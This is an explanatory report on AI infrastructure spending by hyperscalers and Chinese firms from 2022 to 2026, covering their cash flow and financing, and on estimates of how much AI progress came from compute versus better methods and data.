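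The largest hyperscalers spent $159 billion on capital goods in 2022, $154 billion in 2023, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* attributes the seemingly odd dip in the year after ChatGPT came out to cuts by Amazon's cloud division and Meta, and notes that Google needed more than a year to speed up its building noticeably. Microsoft, which already had its partnership with OpenAI, raised its capex by 45% in 2023.

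The next table shows spending by the four biggest spenders, including finance leases. The 2024 figures are calculated from the 2025 growth rates that Platformonomics reports, and the last column shows the companies' guidance as of late October 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $84 billion | $135 billion | About $220 billion |
| Microsoft | $76 billion | $118 billion | About $170 billion |
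| Alphabet | $53 billion | $92 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $39 billion | $72 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $251 billion | $416 billion | About $730 billion |

The 2026 total uses the midpoints of the ranges, as the investors' article *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) does. Oracle plans to spend another $90 billion to $95 billion in its fiscal year ending May 2027. Amazon's 2025 figure includes about $38 billion for warehouses, vans and other things outside its cloud business.

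Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* puts Microsoft's capital spending at $83 billion for 2025. This and other lower figures for Microsoft appear to leave out finance leases, which came to $29 billion that year.

Epoch AI calculated its widely quoted growth rate of about 70% a year by adding up each quarter's cash purchases and new finance leases at five companies, then fitting an exponential curve to the totals from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. The best fit was 72% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%, which means spending doubles about every 15 months. The trend looks somewhat steeper because it starts in 2023, a low year. Vanguard's totals grew by an average of only 38% a year between 2022 and 2025. But growth has not slowed since. If the four companies meet their guidance, their capex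 will rise by about 75% in 2026, even after an accounting change that took roughly $15 billion off Microsoft's figure. Higher component prices account for some of the increase.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle's combined share of capital spending by S&P 500 companies rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025, and analysts cited by S&P Global (2026) expect it to reach 52% by 2028.

By the end of October, none of the four had given a figure for 2027 capital spending. Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said "meaningfully more". In early November the average analyst forecast for the four was $1.04 trillion, according to a note from the investment bank Jefferies, summarised by the Chinese finance site 金融界 in *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). That would be about 42% growth, a clear slowdown. Asianet Newsable's *JPMorgan CEO Sees Hyperscaler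 Spending Hitting $1 Trillion Next Year* (2026) gives other forecasts of up to $1.4 trillion, though the highest covers everyone's AI spending, not just that of the four.

Analysts' forecasts have so far been far too low. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) reports that by August 2026, forecasts for the five companies' fiscal 2027 capex had risen by an average of 183%, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade. The forecast for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. These revisions are a reason to expect spending to exceed forecasts again, but not a strong one, because the companies could pay for the earlier increases out of their own cash and can no longer do so. Oracle expects its capex to peak this fiscal year and next, and Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the race may peak in 2026 or at least pause. Even the consensus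 forecast that Vanguard charts shows spending leveling off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030.

### Chinese companies

China's technology companies are also sharply increasing their AI spending, from a much lower base. In Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright forecast that China's capital spending on AI will double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026 and pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. They estimate the Chinese build-out at 15% to 20% of the American one.

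Tencent, which owns the WeChat messaging app, spent 81 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. Alibaba, China's largest cloud company, spent 50.5 billion yuan, up 60% on a year earlier. Free cash flow was negative 69 billion yuan at Tencent and negative 34.5 billion at Alibaba, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. Part of Tencent's deficit came from paying in advance for computing power, so a single quarter may exaggerate the change.

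The least certain figure is for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which is privately held and publishes no accounts. Its capex was about $25 billion in 2025. An early plan for 2026 was just over $30 billion (The Decoder, *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*), but The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026) later reported that the company was discussing as much as US$70 billion for 2026 and roughly US$100 billion for 2027. The headline's $89 billion is in Singapore dollars. The story's sources said the numbers could change every quarter. If ByteDance spends US$70 billion, it will be investing about half as much as Meta, but the gap in capacity may be smaller because data centres cost less to build in China.

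Wright thinks money will probably matter more to China's position in AI in the long run than American limits on chip exports, which have been the main subject of debate. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports that revenue from the Chinese companies' AI laboratories covers less than 8% of this year's AI capex, and that all of China's AI models together earn about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report combined.

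Jefferies, by contrast, sees the American cloud companies as more exposed than the Chinese ones. Capex at the big Chinese cloud companies was 25% of total sales in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 33% at the American ones, according to Jefferies figures that 金融界 published in *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026). Jefferies reasons that Tencent and Alibaba can earn back the cost of AI chips through better advertising and shopping recommendations, while American cloud companies depend on customers who rent the chips or pay to use closed models. This is a fair argument about investment risk, but spending on chips for shopping recommendations doesn't help China's AI laboratories much, because those chips aren't being used to train frontier models.

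### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Chips and other short-lived equipment account for a growing share of spending. They made up about three quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the quarter to September 2026, up from two thirds in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). CIO Dive reported that Synergy Research Group counted nearly 1,300 hyperscale data centres in late 2025, almost three times as many as in early 2018, with another 770 on the way.

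Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, compared with 63% at the start of 2024. No company publishes a list of its chips, so the institute pieced the figure together:

1. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue.
2. Epoch AI (2026) divides that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates of who bought what.
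3. It compares the result with each company's capex and makes small adjustments.
4. It adds chips from other makers, including the ones Google and Amazon design for themselves, and converts everything into H100-equivalents.

The hyperscalers' share of all AI computing is much higher than their share of Nvidia's sales, mainly because Google and Amazon also use their own chips. Step 2 is the least reliable step. If analysts have credited Meta with chips that Microsoft bought, the figures for both companies are wrong, but the combined 71% barely changes.

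These figures cover who owns the chips, not who uses them to develop frontier AI. To estimate what the five best-resourced frontier developers had at the end of 2025, Epoch AI had to find different evidence for each:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million | An OpenAI memo put it at 1.4 gigawatts; one Amazon site held about 500,000 |
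| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Two known sites in Memphis, plus smaller ones |
| Google DeepMind | Perhaps slightly under 2 million | Google says cloud takes about half of its machine-learning compute |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Perhaps 1 million | Outside estimates that Meta split its chips evenly between frontier AI and recommendations |

The OpenAI estimate is the firmest because two methods give similar numbers of chips. One divides the company's electrical power by the power Nvidia's servers draw, and the other starts from reports that it spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. The estimates in the last two rows are closer to guesses.

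To express these numbers as a share of world capacity, Epoch AI estimated how many chips were running. Makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but buyers take weeks or months to install them. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million were in use, and if it took two, about 12 million. Across this range, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the capacity in use. Google's and Meta's laboratories add about 15 percentage points, and the machines on which cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers add up to five more. This brings the total to between a third and a half of the capacity in use.

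The other chips were probably running smaller companies' models, recommending videos or generating images. Their share is likely to shrink, because OpenAI's computing power grew faster in 2025 than the world total, which tripled. Anthropic's may have grown even faster than OpenAI's.

### Paying for data

Developers need data as well as chips, and they now pay for some of the data they used to take from the web for free. Most of these payments are running costs, so they don't appear in capex figures.

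Licences were the first large data expense. Before its stock-market listing in 2024, the discussion site Reddit told investors that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total, most of them lasting two or three years. In the same year the publisher News Corp sold OpenAI access to its newspapers in a five-year deal that the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, valued at over $250 million. Taking data without paying can cost more. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose work it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

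A model learns little from ordinary web text about how a tax lawyer checks a contract, so developers also hire experts through labelling companies. The experts write example answers, compare a model's attempts, or write marking schemes for others to apply. Each item costs far more than labelling an image for ImageNet did. If a doctor charges $150 an hour and spends half an hour on each case, 100,000 cases cost $7.5 million.

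A newer expense is practice environments for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. An environment might be a copy of an online shop or a company's code, with a list of tasks and a program that checks whether the agent completed them. The agent makes thousands of attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments within a year. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 at just over 40% of OpenAI's, or roughly $7 billion, so spending on environments would be noticeable but small compared with spending on computing.

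The biggest deal of this kind was Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI, a labelling company, for $14.3 billion in June 2025. The price equalled a fifth of Meta's capex for the year and about 16 times Scale's reported revenue for 2024. Meta paid this for a stake without voting rights, so it was plainly buying more than labels. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to run its AI work. OpenAI and Google then cut back their business with Scale, since a labelling company sees what its customers are trying to teach their models. The deal looks expensive as a way of buying data, and it resembles Google's 2013 purchase of DNNresearch more than a data licence.

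### The third quarter of 2026

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for all this out of their operating cash flow. Epoch AI fitted trends to five companies' filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026 and found that operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and cash capex by about 70%. At those rates, the ratio of capex to operating cash flow rises by about 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.38), and a company that spends half of its operating cash flow on capex would be spending all of it in a little over two years.

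For the five companies together, the two lines crossed around the third quarter of 2026. Fitting the cash-flow trend from a different starting quarter moved the crossing to anywhere between the second and fourth quarters, and allowing for seasonal swings delayed it by about one quarter. Epoch AI described these as extrapolations rather than forecasts. The results that four of the companies published in October make it possible to check them:

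| July to September 2026 | Operating cash flow | Cash capex | Free cash flow | When the trend had capex overtaking cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $42 billion | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | Early 2027 |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | About $58 billion | $39 billion | $18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |

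Together the four companies spent about $26 billion more than they took in, so the extrapolation was right for the group, but it was too optimistic for Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's free cash flow had already turned negative in the second quarter, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Meta's turned negative a year earlier than the trend implied (Meta, 2026).

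Amazon's free cash flow over the past twelve months was −$42.4 billion (Amazon, 2026), down from +$14.8 billion a year earlier. Many headlines presented the −$42.4 billion as the result of one quarter. The quarterly figure was −$33.5 billion, according to a Financial Times tally reported by Finance.ua. This implies a total of about −$9 billion for the previous three quarters, so most of the year's deficit arose in the latest one. Amazon collects a lot of cash from Christmas shoppers, so its next quarter will probably look better, but the twelve-month figure already includes one Christmas and is still deeply negative.

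Amazon's free cash flow has been negative before. It was −$23.5 billion in the twelve months to June 2022, after the company expanded its warehouses during the pandemic, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow*. Cash flow recovered once Amazon slowed its building, but this time the company intends to build more.

Microsoft's surplus is partly due to timing and leases. Its total capex was $45.2 billion, of which only $39 billion was cash spent on property and equipment. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports that the company had expected total capex of about $50 billion, but the figure was lower because outside suppliers delivered some capacity late. Even so, Microsoft's free cash flow fell 28% from a year earlier.

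None of the four companies made a loss. Amazon's operating margin of 13.9% was its highest ever. Depreciation on the new machines will reduce profits over the next few years.

### Bonds, leases and new shares

A company whose capital spending exceeds its cash flow can draw on its savings, borrow or sell shares. The hyperscalers are doing all three and also reducing other costs. Meta cut its workforce by 15% in a year, and Microsoft offered buyouts to about 60,000 employees in October. Microsoft expected few of them to accept, according to *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026).

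Alphabet raised far more than the $9.1 billion it needed to fill its third-quarter gap. It issued $28.7 billion in bonds and raised $12.4 billion by gradually selling new shares on the market, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). The share sales fit with a wider plan to raise $85 billion in equity. Alphabet had bought back its own shares for most of the past decade, so selling new ones is a large change in how it treats shareholders. It had earlier sold a 100-year bond, and investors ordered ten times the amount on offer.

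Meta has created a new class of non-voting shares, which lets it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. Finance.ua also reports plans to issue $95 billion of securities with backing from the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Meta used a separate company for its $27 billion Hyperion data centre project in Louisiana, with Meta owning 20% and outside investors owning the rest. Meta leases the buildings, and the payments count as operating costs instead of capex. It has guaranteed the other investors' returns if it decides not to renew the lease. Platformonomics points out that Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet by saying it does not control the project, a claim its auditor did not entirely accept. Because Meta bears much of the loss if it leaves, the arrangement is closer to borrowing than it appears in Meta's accounts.

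JPMorgan expects large AI companies to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026. In September, before the latest results, a London research firm estimated that the four biggest spenders would invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses would generate (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). That estimate already looks low, because the companies' guidance for 2026 and the analysts' consensus for 2027 alone add up to $1.77 trillion.

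Lenders have started to ask for higher returns. Jefferies noted in November that interest rates on corporate bonds had risen relative to those on safe government debt, and that the price of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, had also risen. It thinks the credit market could determine when the investment cycle turns. In October Oracle, the most indebted of the five, promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030, apparently in response to this pressure.

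### The autumn fall in AI stocks

In July 2026, investors were still rewarding some of the spending. Microsoft gained $450 billion of market value in one day after reporting its results, the largest one-day increase for any company, while shares in Meta and Alphabet fell because investors could not see a clear payoff. An analyst quoted by NDTV Profit said investors now cared about the return, whereas a year or more earlier they had cared about how much capacity a company could bring online.

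October's results hit share prices much harder. Alphabet's shares fell by 12% on 29 October, their worst day ever, and Meta's had dropped about 7% the week before. Amazon's fell by as much as 7% in late trading, although *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) reports cloud growth of 39%. Of the four companies, only Microsoft, which had spent less than planned, had a rise in its share price. According to Finance.ua, the four together lost nearly $900 billion in value after their reports.

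The fall then spread, and on 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters listed several worries behind the drop, including how companies would finance the build-out, what it would earn, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. Chip makers' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to slightly below its 5 November level.

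A lower share price makes issuing new shares a more expensive way to raise money. After a 12% fall, a company must issue about 14% more shares to raise the same sum, which dilutes its existing owners further. This would hardly have mattered in 2024, when the companies paid for everything themselves, but they now need outside money. A lower share price does not take cash out of a company, however, and neither Amazon nor Alphabet cut its 2026 guidance.

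### Whether the spending will pay

Cloud revenue is the best evidence that the spending will pay off. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue grew by 103% to $30.7 billion, Microsoft's Azure by 48% to $33.2 billion and Amazon's AWS by 39% to $46 billion. These businesses are also very profitable so far. AWS earned $17.8 billion in operating income and Google Cloud $11.1 billion, each more than a third of its revenue. Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in 2027 and again in 2028.

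A rough calculation suggests that one year's growth in cloud revenue would cover the depreciation on one year's capex if equipment lasts five years, but not if the chips are worth replacing after three. If all four companies divide their 2026 capex of $730 billion as Microsoft divides its own, with three quarters going on equipment that lasts five years and one quarter on buildings that last 25, the yearly depreciation would be about $117 billion. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the three clouds' combined quarterly revenue rose by about $39 billion, or $157 billion a year. That would leave about $40 billion after depreciation for electricity, staff and interest, before counting any gains in advertising. With a three-year life for the equipment, depreciation would be about $190 billion, more than the growth in revenue. Capex in 2027, at the consensus of $1.04 trillion, would add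 another $166 billion a year in depreciation on the five-year assumption, so revenue would have to grow by more each year than it did the year before.

Optimists also point to order backlogs, which are the services that customers have contracted for but not yet used. Google Cloud's backlog stood at $561 billion, AWS's at $578 billion and Oracle's at $664 billion. Much of this business comes from a few customers. If AWS's backlog includes everything that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to spend there, the two companies account for about 43% of it. Anthropic's commitment to Google equals about a fifth of Google's backlog, and much of Oracle's depends on OpenAI and Meta. The cloud companies will collect this money only if their customers can pay, and part of these customers' money comes from the cloud companies themselves.

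The case therefore depends heavily on what AI developers can earn. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the worries are overblown because OpenAI's and Anthropic's growing revenue shows that people will pay for their services. The price of renting AI chips supports her view. It rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which would not have happened if companies had built more than anyone wanted to use. The two developers' combined revenue of roughly $100 billion a year is still small beside $730 billion of capex, but that capex also serves search, advertising and every other cloud customer.

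Sceptics reply that the growth may not last. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than at the end of September, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune cited in December. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion was almost three times that of a year earlier, The Next Web reported. Two flat months matter more at OpenAI than at most companies because it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter and its contracts assume years of fast growth.

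Customers' results are also modest. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune in December, and Gallup found in the third quarter that 16% of employees use it at work every day. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. The economist Jason Furman wrote in November that productivity gains from AI were still "debatable and not large". Companies can buy a technology for a few years in the hope of such gains, but most will eventually expect to get them.

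AI revenue can grow quickly while most offices barely change, because demand is concentrated among programmers and AI developers, who each use enormous amounts of computing. New technologies have also often taken years to show up in productivity statistics, so slow adoption is weaker evidence against the spending than it may seem. However, the figures suggest that much of the future revenue in these contracts has to come from customers who have not yet found a profitable use for AI, while depreciation and interest accrue in the meantime.

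AI can also reduce the revenue of the business that pays for it. Alphabet's advertising sales missed forecasts by $1.4 billion in the third quarter, partly because more people used AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search engine, where the company is still experimenting with advertisements. Its net income fell by 25%, although an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings in other companies explains much of that. Sundar Pichai's argument that investing too little is the greater risk may still hold, but a company can be right to invest and still earn a poor return. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, has said that some AI spending may simply be "table stakes", the price of staying in the game.

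Technology can also advance while investors lose money. John Turner, a financial historian at Queen's University Belfast, calls booms such as the 19th-century railways and the 1990s internet companies "useful bubbles", in which many shareholders lost money but society kept the infrastructure. The comparison is less reassuring for AI because most of the money in this boom is going into chips that their owners expect to replace in about five years, whereas a railway built in 1846 could still carry trains decades later.

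## 2024 to 2026: estimates of how much progress the spending bought

Investors may lose money on the building boom, but developers have already used many of the new chips to train models. It is hard to tell how much of the models' improvement came from those chips, because methods improved over the same years, often at the same companies.

### The gain that compute does not explain

The best-known attempt to separate the two is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on predicting the next word in the same few collections of text. They then took the Chinchilla formula, which predicts a model's loss from its parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and let each parameter and token count for more every year:

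loss = A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and amount of text. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so compute efficiency grows at the rate a + b. The best fit for a + b was about 0.99, so the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

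The formula has no term for any particular invention. It attributes any improvement that growth in N and D does not explain to the passage of time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this with how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that more labour and capital cannot explain.

Extended over about a decade, the trend implies that better methods were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues gave this figure for 2014–2023, but later papers usually apply it to 2012–2023. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold, so the combined gain was equivalent to a 22-billion-fold increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, compute accounts for about 58% of the total.

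In a second calculation, which estimated how much each factor lowered the models' error, compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement. Its share was larger in later comparisons. Larger models and more text explained 81% of the improvement between a simple 2012 network and GPT-3, and 93% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

The 22,000 is an extrapolation, and the largest gain that Ho and colleagues could observe directly was below 10,000. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho concedes that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate up to nine times lower, and calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

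### Removing the inventions one by one

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain through ablation experiments. They trained a small modern transformer, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The parts included the formula for each neuron's output, the method for tracking word order, and the rule for adjusting parameters during training.

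Most of these changes saved less than a factor of two. The measured savings multiply to 21.7, but all the changes together, including the switch to the transformer, saved only a factor of 7.9 because the improvements overlap. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each token, brought the total to about 76, leaving a gap of roughly 290-fold.

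The team suspected that some inventions help larger models more, so they trained transformers and LSTMs (the leading language networks before transformers) at a range of sizes. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the error no model can avoid, from each loss. The remaining loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is training compute.

Because of the small difference between these exponents, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with compute C. The transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2017, the ratio is about 77. By contrast, a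 modern transformer and one with parts from 2017 improved with compute at almost the same rate.

The other invention whose value depends on scale is the Chinchilla correction, which matters little for small models. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

| Source of the efficiency gain | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of total |
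|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7-fold | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two gains multiply to about 1,300, which is 88% of the gain the team could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale (3.12 ÷ 3.53). Two inventions account for nearly all of the explained gain, and both help this much only when a developer has a large budget. At 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better methods might have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give for hardware.

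This makes it misleading to treat compute and methods as separate causes. Suppose a company adopted the transformer in 2017 and invented nothing afterwards. If it raised its training compute a thousandfold, its advantage over an LSTM would grow about 15-fold. A study like the one by Ho and colleagues would count that growth as progress in methods, although the company had only bought more chips. The estimate also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but makes no gain relative to ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at about twofold.

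The evidence for this comes from very small models. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. Reaching 2023 budgets requires extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while holding the results at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the calculation gave 6,930-fold, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The two inventions kept a majority share in every sensitivity test, so that conclusion is firmer than the 3,360-fold total or the 88% figure. Better tuning might still have helped the LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale up.

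Cunningham and colleagues accept that past methods favoured large budgets but suggest another reason. Researchers may have looked for methods that reward more compute because they expected to have more of it. With a fixed budget, they might have found different methods. If so, the result describes what happened while spending grew but overstates how much progress would have been lost without that growth.

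### Better data

Neither study isolates the effect of better data. Ho and colleagues could not tell whether newer models learned more from each token because of better methods or better text. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They looked only at pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and scored the models mainly on multiple-choice questions. With 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

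These models were also small, and Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large ones, which can train on more poor text without harm. They also warn against dismissing the work on model design, because much of it went into making huge training runs possible. For example, a method that keeps a run on 100,000 chips from failing saves no compute in a small test.

Better data can be expensive too. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points to the sums developers pay labelling companies, and to synthetic examples that resemble the tests. Developers often use a large model to produce such examples for a smaller one. Epoch AI notes that researchers usually leave out the large model's compute and count only the smaller model's training compute, which makes the smaller model look extremely efficient.

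### The cost of finding better methods

Developers also need compute to discover which methods work. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its computing bill in 2024, using financial documents that reporters had seen. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models, and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion and added the training figure to get $5 billion for R&D.

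It then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5, which probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Renting 63,000 chips for 120 days at $2.10 per chip per hour, near the middle of these ranges, would cost about $380 million. All the final runs together cost roughly $500 million, or 10% of R&D compute spending. The other 90% went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

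Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. Final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The OpenAI figures are less reliable because the documents dated from September 2024 and included projections for the rest of the year. The shares also measure spending rather than computing operations, and since chips sit idle more often during experiments, experiments probably account for less than 90% of the operations.

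The size of the final training run is a poor guide to what a model cost to develop. GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but that doesn't show that progress no longer depended on money. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop in total than GPT-4.5.

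Some of this spending produces no useful result, because experiments fail and rival companies pay separately to learn the same things. But small tests are often misleading. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, a company that can afford only small tests may also make the opposite mistake and reject a method that would have worked well in a large model.

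### Estimates of yearly efficiency gains

Current estimates range from about 2.1-fold a year to 10-fold. Over five years, the lower rate gives a gain of about 40-fold and the higher one 100,000-fold, but they do not measure the same thing:

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | About 2.5-fold as Cunningham and colleagues cite it; 2.1-fold in the revised paper | Pretraining at the largest scales up to 2023, compared with LSTMs |
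| Ho and colleagues | About 3-fold | Pretraining from 2012 to 2023, including better data |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold as Cunningham and colleagues cite it; 3-fold as Epoch AI does | All training, though mostly pretraining in practice |
| Epoch AI | About 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 | All training, including post-training and better data |

Post-training is what developers do after pretraining to make a model follow instructions and solve problems. It has improved rapidly since 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. The lower estimates mostly leave out these improvements. Ho tries to include them in the 10-fold figure, but that figure is a personal judgement rather than a calculation, and Ho writes that it might change from day to day.

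MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate. Using the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute, it finds that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. This measure is the right one for estimating how soon a smaller company can copy an existing model, but it is less useful for estimating how fast the best models improve, because a follower can learn from the leader's methods and outputs.

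*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) makes the same distinction using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates that higher compute explains 80% to 90% of the best models' performance on MMLU-Pro, a difficult set of exam questions. In its data, the best models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods that all developers shared improved 7.5-fold. Methods mattered much more at lower levels of performance. The compute that the major developers needed to reach a fixed, low score fell 50-fold.

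The figure of 5,000, which compares Meta's Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, is probably much too high. Meta trained Llama 2's 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI's estimates of GPT-4.5's chips and training time suggest around 2.6 × 10²⁶, or about 300 times as many. Llama 2 was also not the best model of its period, since GPT-4 was already out. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compute grew only about 12-fold on these rough figures, not far above the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods. Compute still contributed more than shared methods, but 80% to 90% looks like an upper estimate of its share for those two years.

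### DeepSeek

The strongest case against the importance of large budgets came from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund. In December 2024 it released V3, a model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and in January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1. In its technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value as investors wondered whether developers would need so many chips.

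DeepSeek calculated its $5.6 million figure by multiplying 2.79 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Its report said this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, the further training that turned V3 into R1, and the cost of buying 2,048 chips, which would be about $60 million at $30,000 each. DeepSeek's full R&D computing bill would have been about $58 million if the final run made up the same share of R&D compute as at OpenAI, or about $25 million if it made up the same share as at MiniMax. Both estimates are far more than $5.6 million but a small fraction of OpenAI's $5 billion.

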